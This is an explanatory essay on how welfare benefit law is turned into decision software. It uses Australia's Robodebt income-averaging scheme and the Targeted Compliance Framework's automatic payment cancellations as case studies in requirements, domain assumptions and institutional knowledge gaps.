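# What AI and software developers fail to know about the institutions their systems enter

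## How a benefits decision is made, and who builds the software behind it

Governments use software to decide who receives welfare payments, how much each person gets, and whether the state has paid someone too much. Some of these programs apply fixed rules to the facts of a claim. Others use past cases to estimate how likely a new claim is to contain an error or fraud. In Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, among other places, such systems worked as their makers intended and still operated unlawfully or caused serious harm. One explanation is that the makers did not know the law, the office routines or the lives of the people the software would affect, though critics reply that somebody usually did know.

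These decisions matter because many people live on the payments. In Australia, benefits take up about a fifth of the federal budget and supply more than 70% of the income of the poorest fifth of households, according to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study of the country's best-known benefits failure.

The developer of a system is whoever designs or builds it, whether an agency's own staff, a contractor or an AI company. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on real cases. Automated decision-making means that software makes, or in effect settles, an official decision about a person. Several layers of text, each written by different people, come between the benefit law a parliament passes and the code a developer writes.

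### One claim, from statute to appeal

A person in Australia who loses a job and claims unemployment benefit must meet conditions that Parliament sets in statute and keeps changing. The version of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* in force on 1 July 2022 was compilation number 152. Ministers fill in details through regulations, which officials in a policy department draft. Before the Australian Government (2025) replaced one set of family assistance rules, the Department of Social Services consulted the education department and Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments. The drafters depend on that consultation because they do not run the offices where their rules will apply.

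Officials don't usually work from the Act itself either. The Department of Social Services restates the law for them in its *Guides to Social Policy Law*, and reminds them that the text is only a guide and that decisions must rest on the law. Version 1.344 of the Social Security Guide came out on 26 October 2026, with another update due eight days later. *Using the Social Security Guide* describes its 12 parts, which run from checking claims to recovering debts. If the guide leaves out a condition, that condition still binds the agency, but an official who follows the guide will miss it. Services Australia writes its own procedures for staff, which it publishes as *Operational information*. So the people who know what a rule is for and the people who know how a claim moves through an office work in different organisations. Clarke and colleagues count more than 100 support programmes, with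 policy spread over several departments and delivery concentrated in one agency.

The agency next restates law and policy as business rules, from which programmers can write software. Analysts break the law into conditions that a computer can test, but ordinary words are often too ambiguous to convert directly. The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) gives the example of "mother" in *The meaning of requirements*. A reader cannot tell whether the word includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers until someone writes down a rule for recognising a mother. An official can put off such a question until a hard case turns up, but a program needs a rule in advance, so an analyst who doesn't notice the question will answer it by accident.

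The programmers who turn the business rules into code often work for a private firm. In Colorado, Deloitte has programmed the state's benefits system since 2018, at a cost of at least $315 million by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). County employees use that system to decide claims. One moderately complex application could take them through 80 screens, the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports. A county worker who notices that a rule produces wrong results has a different employer from the programmer who could change it, and a state department stands between them.

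According to *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022), errors can pass unnoticed at every step from policy to business requirements to code to data, and for most citizens the code then becomes the policy in practice. In *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for law, researchers coded French family benefits directly from the statute and compared their results with the official online simulator. The simulator's code lacked an exception under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The maintainers corrected it after the researchers told them. The simulator was a calculator for the public, so the case shows how easily an exception can be left out, but not that any family lost money. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers of American benefits systems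 built wrong rules into the software, usually through mistake or inattention, and these errors harmed claimants.

Britain's Universal Credit, a working-age benefit that people claim online, shows the same kind of loss in a live system. Computer Weekly's *Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system* summarises a Child Poverty Action Group report that says the law lets some groups claim up to a month early, but the system accepts no early claims. New Start's *Digital Universal Credit system denying claimants support, research shows* reports the charity's finding that if officials cannot verify one child in a family, the system withholds support for all the children, contrary to the regulations. The charity campaigns for claimants, and its reading of the regulations is one side's. It also points out in *You reap what you code* (2023) that the government does not publish the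 source code, so outsiders cannot compare the coded rules with the law line by line.

A person or a computer then decides the claim. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows a computer to make the decision if an officer is responsible for operating it. Section 6A of Australia's Administration Act is a similar provision, which Services Australia lists under the heading "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions".

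The "may" in that heading gives the agency discretion, a legal power to choose, whereas "must" would impose a duty. If the agency must reject late claims, a program can apply the rule as well as a person can. But if it may reject them, someone has to consider why each claim was late. A programmer who codes "may" as "reject" has made that choice for every claimant. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, draws on older studies of public offices to argue that automation moves discretion from the frontline staff who deal with claimants to the people who design the system. A frontline official could soften a rule in a single case, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

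The claimant learns the result from a notice, which can give a reason without letting the claimant test it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who is told only that their risk score was 0.73. That person cannot check the data behind the score or see what a different answer would have changed. Stewart also lists other obstacles to a challenge: there may be no forum to hear it, no standard for judging it, or no remedy if it succeeds.

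An Australian claimant can ask the agency to reconsider a decision and can then apply to a tribunal for merits review. The tribunal reconsiders the whole decision and can replace it with its own, whereas a court that reviews a decision for lawfulness usually sends it back to the agency. The tribunal's ruling corrects one person's payment, but the business rule that produced the error stays the same unless someone tells the people who maintain it about the ruling.

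Suppose, finally, that the agency writes two years later to say that it paid this person too much. The burden of proof, the rule for who must prove a disputed fact, now matters a great deal. A person who applies for a benefit has to show that they meet the conditions, but an agency that asserts a debt ordinarily needs evidence for it. Software can shift that burden to the person without any change in the law, if it sends a letter asking for old payslips and treats a lack of reply as confirmation of the debt. Under Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, people had to produce records of income from years earlier or face recovery action.

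### How software can meet its specification and fail

Software engineers have an exact way of describing what goes wrong in such cases. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), and Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, reproduces their conditions word for word. They separate three sets of statements. The requirements, R, describe what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification, S, describes what the system must do. The domain assumptions, D, are beliefs about the world outside the software that must be true for the specification to give the right result. (Zave and Jackson wrote K, for knowledge; later versions use D.) The design work is complete only when

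D, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows by proof from D and S together. Zave and Jackson also require a proof that D and S do not contradict each other. Anything at all follows from a contradiction, so without this second condition a nonsensical specification would satisfy every requirement on paper.

D is necessary because a program can respond only to what reaches it, such as keystrokes, sensor signals and records, while the customer's requirements usually concern things outside the program. In Jackson's example of a lift, the customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the software only reads sensors and switches a motor. Facts about the motor, the shaft and the sensors connect what the software does to where the car stops. If one of those supposed facts is false, the software can meet its specification and the car will still stop in the wrong place.

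Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering* with the example of an airliner that overran a wet runway. The table puts their example beside a benefits case from the Law Gazette, which reported that Universal Credit's online system would not process a claim without a National Insurance number, the identifier Britain uses for tax and benefits.

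| | Airliner | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust works exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway | Everyone who meets the legal conditions gets paid on time |
| D | The aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn | Everyone who meets the legal conditions already has a National Insurance number |
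| S | Allow reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive | Pay eligible claims on time if they include a number; hold all others |
| Where D is false | On a wet runway the wheels slide without turning | The regulations do not require the number first, and some people lack one |
| Result | The pilot cannot engage reverse thrust | Eligible people wait for their first payment |

In the right-hand column, if every eligible person has a number (D) and the system pays every eligible claim that includes one (S), then every eligible person gets paid (R). A tester who compared the software with S would find no fault, but D is false, because some eligible people have no number. The D in that column is a reconstruction, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone at the department wrote it down or even thought it. The formula still applies, because S does not secure R without D. Whoever approved S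 was therefore relying on D, knowingly or not.

Misaligned behaviour here means behaviour that follows S but departs from R, where the law or the benefit programme determines R. The phrase does not imply that the system has goals of its own. In an ordinary bug, the program departs from S. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) distinguishes verification, which checks the program against the specification and the specification against the stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether the developers found all the requirements and domain properties that matter. The refusal of early Universal Credit claims looks like a missing requirement, and the National Insurance rule like a false assumption. Only validation would find either mistake, and *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that validation depends heavily on knowledge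 of the domain. Developers who lack that knowledge are therefore the most likely to make these mistakes and are poorly placed to find them without help.

A benefits office cannot apply the formula as precisely as it is written. Godfrey and colleagues call it a guideline because any description of the real world is an approximation, and they add that even S is inexact for a system trained on data. In welfare law, R can be uncertain too, because lawyers may disagree about what a section requires until a court rules, sometimes years after the software went live.

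### Five ways to leave the institution out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that computer scientists working on fair machine learning can fall into when they treat the social setting as outside their system. The framing trap is to model only the software when the outcome, such as a bail decision, also depends on the judge who reads its score. The portability trap is to move a tool to a setting where its assumptions do not hold. The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole of an idea like fairness, which people also settle through procedure, context and political argument. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. The solutionism trap is to start from the technology without asking whether the problem is best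 solved with technology at all.

Most of these traps fit the formula. Framing, portability and ripple effects each make D false, because its assumptions leave out the people around the software, hold only in another setting, or stop holding once the system arrives. Jackson made the last point in 1997, writing that D must describe the world as it will be once the system is running, which is hard to predict where human habits are involved. Formalism makes R incomplete, because the written requirement captures only part of what the law or the public means. Solutionism comes earlier, before there is any S to write. Selbst and colleagues argue from examples, many of them risk scores in American courts, and do not measure how often each trap occurs. Their list is more useful as questions to ask about a project than as evidence of why projects fail.

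### Who knew

A false assumption or a missing requirement does not show who knew about it. Sometimes nobody on the project did. This seems to be true of the French overseas exception, since the rule was in the published law and the simulator's maintainers fixed their code once somebody pointed it out. The remedy in such cases is to read the statute closely or watch the office at work.

In other cases, someone on another team knew what the developers did not. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, discuss earlier research that traced many compliance problems to developers who were unaware of their legal duties or confused about them. They report that this is partly because organisations see compliance as a matter for lawyers, not engineers. Much of that discussion concerned companies and privacy law, so it applies to benefits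 agencies only by analogy, but the same problem could easily arise there because separate departments handle policy and delivery. More research would add little in these cases, since the knowledge already exists and has to reach the person writing the rule.

A different problem arises when someone knew and gave a warning, but a person with authority set it aside. Training the developers would not help in that case. Clarke and colleagues write that the government kept running Robodebt for three years after ample evidence against it had built up.

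An assumption can also be true when the developer relies on it and become false later, because parliament amends the law or people change how they work. This can overlap with the other situations. For example, the officials who drafted an amendment know what has changed on the day it passes, but the people maintaining the code may not hear for months.

### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

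Telling these situations apart requires knowing who knew what, and when, and the agency usually holds the evidence. Clarke and colleagues had to work from published sources because the department behind Robodebt resisted requests for information from its clients, their lawyers and a parliamentary committee. A royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, can compel an agency to produce documents and can question witnesses under oath. The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a fairly sympathetic report on the scheme in 2017. In 2023 the Royal Commission found that senior executives in two departments had set out to mislead and impede the Ombudsman, and that the office's conduct of its investigation could reasonably be seen as letting the agency shape the report. Internal emails and sworn testimony therefore deserve much more weight as evidence of who knew what than an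 account based on what an agency chose to hand over.

Investigators judge with hindsight even when they work from documents. They know which of a thousand memos turned out to matter, but the official who received it had the other 999 to read as well. A warning that looks unmistakable in a final report may have looked like routine caution on the day. A dated email can prove that someone received a warning, but deciding how clear the danger should have been to that person requires judgement.

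Selection bias is a harder problem, and better evidence about any single case cannot fix it. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, and does not claim that access causes success. Inquiries are even more prone to this bias, because governments set them up after something has gone badly wrong. Even if every failed system rested on an unwritten assumption, that would not prove that unwritten assumptions cause failure, because the systems that work may rest on just as many.

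Studying systems that did not fail helps avoid this problem. Dedyaev compares six American welfare systems. One is Michigan's fraud detection software, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Another is a Los Angeles County programme that uses the same class of predictive model to prevent homelessness and has reduced it substantially, according to preliminary assessments. Dedyaev attributes the difference mainly to who bears the consequences of a wrong prediction, which is the government in Los Angeles but was the claimant in Michigan. Six cases are too few to confirm this explanation, but it could not have come from studying Michigan alone.

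## How Robodebt turned a legal test into the wrong arithmetic

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared tax records with benefit records to find people who seemed to have been overpaid, and billed several hundred thousand of them for debts it had no lawful basis to claim. The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits service. It calculated the debts by dividing a year's pay into equal fortnights, which anyone can redo by hand.

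### What the Act required

The *Social Security Act 1991* tests income fortnight by fortnight. Austudy, a payment for students aged 25 or over, is the maximum fortnightly rate minus an amount that depends on the person's income. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) quotes the rule in section 1067L, under which income counts "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". Someone who earns a full wage until the end of January and nothing in February can therefore receive the full payment in February. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), links this rule to the payments' purpose of supporting people when they need it.

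Australia does use a yearly income test for another payment, Family Tax Benefit, as a reader points out in a comment on the policy blog Austaxpolicy. Parliament chose different periods for different payments, so a developer has to know which period applies to each.

Under sections 1222A and 1223 of the Act, the government can reclaim a past payment only if the person was not entitled to it. Victoria Legal Aid represented Deanna Amato, a former student, in her test case against the scheme. Her lawyers argued that an official must have a rational basis for deciding that a debt exists before demanding payment. They relied on *Hangan*, a 1982 case in which the judges rejected the government's argument that an earlier version of the debt rule was "self-operating", meaning that it applied without anyone making a decision. They also pointed out that the agency could compel employers and banks to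 hand over records, and that the Act spreads income over longer periods only in listed situations, none of which applied to Amato. These were one side's arguments, but the government gave up the case before trial.

### From a tax record to a debt

Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office how much they paid each worker in the financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. They also give dates of employment, but may give the whole year instead of exact dates. The Department obtained these figures and compared them by computer with the income that people had reported to Centrelink while receiving benefits.

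The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides in Amato's case accepted, describes how the comparison worked in 2017. If a person had received benefits for a quarter of the year, the program took a quarter of that year's pay and checked it against what the person had reported. So even this first screening assumed that people earn at the same rate whether or not they are receiving benefits.

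When the figures differed, the Department wrote to the person to ask them to confirm or correct the tax office's information. To correct it, they needed pay details from up to five years earlier. According to the overview in barnoldlaw, the Department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business. The staff who set up the system left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

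The Department averaged the income of people who did not reply, people whose explanation it did not accept, and people who logged on and confirmed the figure. Many confirmed it because they had earned that much in the year. The Department did not warn them that it would then spread the money evenly over the dates the employer had given.

The program replaced the income the person had reported for each benefit fortnight with the average, recalculated the benefit, and added up the differences. The Department treated the total as a debt and could add a 10% penalty. It then took instalments from people's current benefits, used debt collectors to pursue those who no longer received benefits, and seized tax refunds.

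The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name across two records. Fixing these bugs would not have removed the averaging, because averaging was part of the specification.

### The income figure, the burden of proof and the human check

Officials had matched tax data with benefit data for years before 2015. They used the results to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The agency could raise a debt only after these steps. By late 2016 the Department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

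Robodebt changed the income figure used to determine a debt. Officials had averaged income before, but LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that they did so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the result reliable. Under the new scheme, the average applied automatically unless the person supplied better information, so a discrepancy that had once been a reason to investigate was now enough to produce a bill.

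The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the person. The Department had good reason to expect that most people would not meet it, since only about 40% of those it wrote to in the 2015 pilots made contact. Letters went to the last address on file, and people who had left the benefits system years earlier had often moved. By 27 January 2017, the Department's figures showed debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version. Averaging was the usual outcome, although officials later defended it as a last resort.

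Robodebt also removed the human check, at least at first. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. From February 2017 the Department ran a revised version in which compliance officers again handled the cases of people who did not reply. According to the Statement of Agreed Facts, their instructions let them use averaged tax data as "suitable information" about income, but not the fortnightly amounts that the person had reported at the time, unless someone had verified those amounts. An officer who thought an average looked wrong, but found no payslips on file and got no answer by telephone, still had to apply it.

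In the formula D, S ⊢ R, the legal requirement R was that the agency recover only overpayments it could show. The specification S required the program and the officers to raise a debt whenever the average implied one and nobody had disproved it. For S to satisfy R, the domain assumptions D would have had to include the false belief that people earn evenly through the year. Even if that belief had been true, S would not have satisfied R, because S left out the requirement of proof. If a claimant did earn the same amount every fortnight, the average would give the right debt, but an official who did not know the pay was steady would still have no evidence for that debt.

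### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to keep the sums easy. Someone works for half the year and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person receives a benefit of $500 and has no other income. The first $100 of income in a fortnight is free, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. For a fortnight's income y above $100, then, the reduction is

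r(y) = 0.5 × (y − 100)

until the benefit runs out at an income of $1,100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit according to the average | outside the debt calculation | $50 |

The person earned $26,000 in the year, or $1,000 a fortnight averaged over 26 fortnights. At that income the benefit falls by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450. The system therefore calculates a $450 overpayment for each of the 13 benefit fortnights, for a total debt of $5,850, when the true debt is zero. A 10% penalty would add $585.

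Every record in this example is accurate. The employer reported the right total, and the claimant truthfully reported no income. The 2017 screening would still have flagged the case, because it would have compared half the year's pay, $13,000, with the zero the claimant had reported. If the claimant then logged on and truthfully confirmed earning $26,000 that year, the confirmation would have led to the debt.

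### When averaging gives the right answer

The average equals a person's actual fortnightly income only if they earned the same amount in every fortnight between the dates the employer gave. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of such steady pay.

Averaging can also give the right total when pay varies, provided that the person is on benefit for the whole year and every fortnight's income falls in the same band of the income test, within which each extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same amount. Suppose a claimant on the same invented benefit earns $200 in 13 fortnights and $400 in the other 13, but reports nothing and so receives the full $500 every fortnight. The correct reductions are $50 and $150 a fortnight, which add up to $2,600 over the year.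 Averaging gives an income of $300 and a reduction of $100 in each of the 26 fortnights, which also adds up to $2,600. Each fortnight's reduction is wrong by $50, but the errors cancel because each extra dollar of income between $200 and $400 reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

The errors from averaging no longer cancel out when a claimant's income crosses a point where the reduction rate changes. If the same claimant earned nothing in 13 fortnights and $400 in each of the other 13, the true overpayment would be 13 × $150 = $1,950. Averaging the income to $200 gives 26 × $50 = $1,300, which is too low because it applies the $100 free amount even to fortnights when the claimant earned nothing. Averaging makes the overpayment too high when some fortnights' pay is above $1,100, where the benefit has already run out. In the first example, the whole debt was false because averaging moved wages from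 months when the person was working into months when they were not.

Under the 2017 comparison, people who had reported honestly would show a discrepancy only if they had earned at a different rate while on benefit than over the year as a whole. The honest claimants flagged by the screening were therefore those for whom the average was wrong. The screening also flagged people who had under-reported, and the letters and debts did not separate the two groups.

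### What the departments could have known about people's pay

In a report for the Royal Commission, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford examined whether anyone could reasonably have assumed steady incomes. He notes in his Austaxpolicy summary that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. One such measure, the Working Credit, lets unemployed people keep more of their benefit when they pick up some work. Students have a more generous version, the Income Bank. These changes encouraged the irregular earnings that the averaging rule ignored.

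Whiteford also analysed departmental records of people on the main working-age and student payments from 2010-11 to 2018-19. People on these payments made up about 91% of those the scheme reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Among recipients who had any income, the share whose income stayed stable over a financial year was under 3% for youth payments, about 5% for both Austudy and Newstart (the unemployment payment), and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their own average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200.

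Movement on and off benefits made the problem worse. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of the 2015-16 financial year. About 500,000 more joined during the year and 325,000 left. Anyone who had a job before joining or after leaving was in much the same position as the person in the invented example. Students had a further difficulty, because the Australian academic year starts early in the calendar year, about halfway through the financial year.

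Officials couldn't have consulted all of these records in 2015, because some cover later years. But the early records showed the same pattern and were already in the government's files when officials designed the scheme. The national statistics office had also found in 2014 that about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Government lawyers had raised the legal point in writing that same year. Whiteford recalls thinking, when he wrote about the scheme in 2017, that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

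### Amato's debt

Deanna Amato worked for a café during the 2011-12 financial year, began full-time study in February 2012, and received Austudy from 4 April. She reported her wages fortnight by fortnight. Five years later the Department obtained her tax record, which showed $24,811 from the café between 1 July 2011 and 30 June 2012.

An automated tool divided $24,811 by 366 days to get $67.79 a day, then multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. That figure replaced every amount Amato had reported between 21 March and 26 June 2012. The result was a calculated overpayment of $2,924.28, to which the Department added a penalty of $291.10. Austudy had paid her $2,882.20 for the period, so the calculated overpayment was about $42 more than she had received. The calculation had included a fortnight for which she got no payment. An officer noticed this in 2019 and cut the debt to $2,504.42,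 but kept the averaged income.

The letters went to a house she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87, and she found out from her accountant the following January.

Amato sued in June 2019. On 9 July the Department used its legal powers to request her pay details from the café, which supplied them a week later. Using her actual wages, the Department found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in another. It had also failed to pay her $482.83 for the fortnight before her payments began. Overall, it owed her $485.16. Her lawyers chose a strong case, so the amount by which her debt fell is weak evidence about the average claimant. But the employer's records had been available all along, and under the older practice an officer would have asked for them before raising any debt.

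The government conceded every point just before trial, as the welfare law scholar Carney (2019) reported. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. Eight days later the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed a debt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists the legal faults as the use of average instead of actual income, the reversal of the burden of proof and a failure to apply the correct standard of proof. Together these faults left the debt decisions without evidence, which makes a decision "irrational" in administrative law. Because the case settled, no judge had to weigh a full defence of averaging. But the government's Solicitor-General had already advised against averaging, and tribunal members had been setting aside averaged debts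 for years.

### Refunds and settlements

On the day the government announced the change, people with averaged debts began a class action. In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected on averaged debts and cancel the unpaid amounts. It paid back $746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of the class action. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the settlement as interest for certain members of the class.

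The Royal Commission then published many thousands of documents, a large number of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members tried to reopen the settlement. They wanted to argue that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, which could amount to the civil wrong of misfeasance in public office. On 23 June 2026 the court set aside its 2021 orders and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. The judge, Beach (2026), explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that up to $475 million of the new settlement is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The allegation about what officials knew did not go to trial.

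SBS, the public broadcaster, reported that about 125,000 people had registered. Most can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payment is $1,750 for people if the government collected money from them on a wholly averaged debt, or collected more than a later recalculation showed they owed. Others with averaged debts can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. People who are assessed individually can get up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the payments expects to make the fixed ones between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start on the individual ones in mid-2028.

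### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the scheme's size differ, sometimes by a lot. The table adds two official sources to those above: *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, and *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, which includes a statement by the responsible minister.

| Source | People with debts | Amount claimed | Amount collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accountability and justice* | 433,000 | $1.73 billion | almost $752 million, from 381,000 people |
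| Beach | 433,000 | at least $1.763 billion | $751 million, from 381,000 people |
| Carney | 526,000 | $1.751 billion | not given |
| Shorten | 526,000 | $1.76 billion | not given |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up people and debts. Carney counts 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, or about three debts for every two people. LSJ reports refunds for approximately 430,000 "debts", but that figure looks like the court's count of people.

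The gap between 433,000 and 526,000 people is harder to explain. The categories in the 2026 settlement show how much a head count can depend on definitions. Some people had debts based only partly on averaging, some had averaged debts that the agency later recalculated from real pay records, and some answered the first letter with their own figures and received debts that involved no averaging. Counting more of these groups would raise the number of people. But adding 93,000 people makes almost no difference to the amount claimed, so definitions may not fully explain the gap.

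The sums of money are also easy to confuse. The $1.751 billion includes both refunded and cancelled debts, so adding the $746 million in refunds would count them twice. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) put the 2021 settlement at $1.2 billion, about ten times the $112 million that the court approved. The larger figure evidently includes refunds and debt cancellations that the government had already promised.

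Carney and SBS put the total cost at about $2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the $1.751 billion, the $112 million from 2021 and the $548.5 million from 2026. But about $1 billion of that is money the government demanded and never collected, so it has paid back or agreed to pay roughly $1.4 billion.

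## A law that changed while the software stayed the same

Robodebt's income averaging had no lawful basis from the start. In a second Australian case, the software matched the law for almost four years, at least in automatically cancelling job seekers' payments. On 8 April 2022 an amendment let officials choose whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically for another two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reconstructs the failure from the agencies' emails and answers to questions.

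Many unemployed Australians have to do certain tasks, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments, in return for their benefit. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system that supports it. Services Australia decides on penalties. For most people, organisations contracted by DEWR, known as providers, set the tasks and report when someone misses one.

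Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can manage their tasks, they enter the Penalty Zone. The first failure there costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks. After the third, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks, then apply again. In 2025 a single person's payment was already below the poverty line the Ombudsman quoted, $978 a fortnight.

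### The second question that "may" created

Section 42AF(2) of the Administration Act governs the third failure. Under the wording in force until April 2022, an official "must" impose the penalty if satisfied that someone had persistently failed to do their tasks and had no reasonable excuse. The amending Act replaced "must" with "may". The government's explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill in Parliament, said officials could now decline to impose the penalty if it would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". It gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person might have no reasonable excuse, but an official could still think four weeks without income was too much.

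| Step after a third reported failure | Law before 8 April 2022 | Law from 8 April 2022 | Practice from 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides; if yes, the payment continues | The same | The same |
| If not, is cancelling the right response? | The question does not arise | An official must consider it | Nobody considered it |
| Outcome | The official must cancel | The official may cancel | The software cancelled as soon as the official recorded the failure |

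An official looked at every case. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Officials were therefore not simply approving what providers reported, but they considered only whether the job seeker had an excuse. An official who found no excuse but thought cancellation too harsh had no step at which to act on that view. The Ombudsman found that officials never considered whether cancellation was too harsh, so rewriting the software without also changing their instructions would not have made the decisions lawful.

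Parliament changed the requirements, R in the formula D, S ⊢ R, but nobody changed the specification, S. The old specification could have produced the right outcomes under the new law only if cancellation was right whenever someone lacked an excuse. The late arrival in the explanatory memorandum is a counterexample.

The case leaves open whether a computer may ever exercise a discretion. Section 6A allows automated decisions, but according to the Ombudsman's guidance, Australian courts have not definitively answered that question. In this case, neither a person nor a program exercised the discretion. The finding that the agencies acted contrary to law is an ombudsman's opinion, not a court ruling, but DEWR also calls the cancellations unlawful in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

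### What each team thought the others knew

DEWR told the Ombudsman in February 2025 that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had planned no changes to either. Services Australia already restored payments immediately when people gave a reasonable excuse shortly after losing them, and the amendment was partly meant to support this. The people who asked for "may" seem to have seen it as permission for what staff already did. But an official with a power to choose has to make the choice in each case, and the software did not allow for that.

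DEWR's policy team, which knew that the cancellations were automatic, instructed the department's lawyers on the amendment. The lawyers drafted it without considering how it would affect the cancellations. According to DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording would do. DEWR also said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions", which is hard to reconcile with its other explanation because the cancellations were already automated.

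DEWR gave this account about four years after the drafting, while under investigation, and a mutual misunderstanding is a more comfortable explanation than somebody having seen the problem. Its dealings with Services Australia are better documented. In April 2021 DEWR sent the agency a draft of the bill and described the change from "must" to "may" as more flexibility. It said it did not want to change how policies or processes worked at this stage. On 23 April Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet.

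They met on 27 April. Afterwards DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that the process in the Social Security Guide would stay the same. It added that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work, and that they could look again if any turned up later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had considered the question, and no sign that Services Australia raised it again before the bill went to Parliament a month later.

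Services Australia had asked about the word that mattered almost a year before the law took effect. DEWR replied by explaining what it intended, which did not settle what legal effect the word would have once Parliament enacted it. The Ombudsman partly blames haste, since this was a small part of a large bill that officials were preparing quickly. DEWR said it had consulted other bodies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of this. Those bodies could hardly have spotted the conflict unless DEWR had told them about the automation.

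When the amendment took effect, the agencies updated one piece of subordinate legislation. They left their policies, procedures and software alone.

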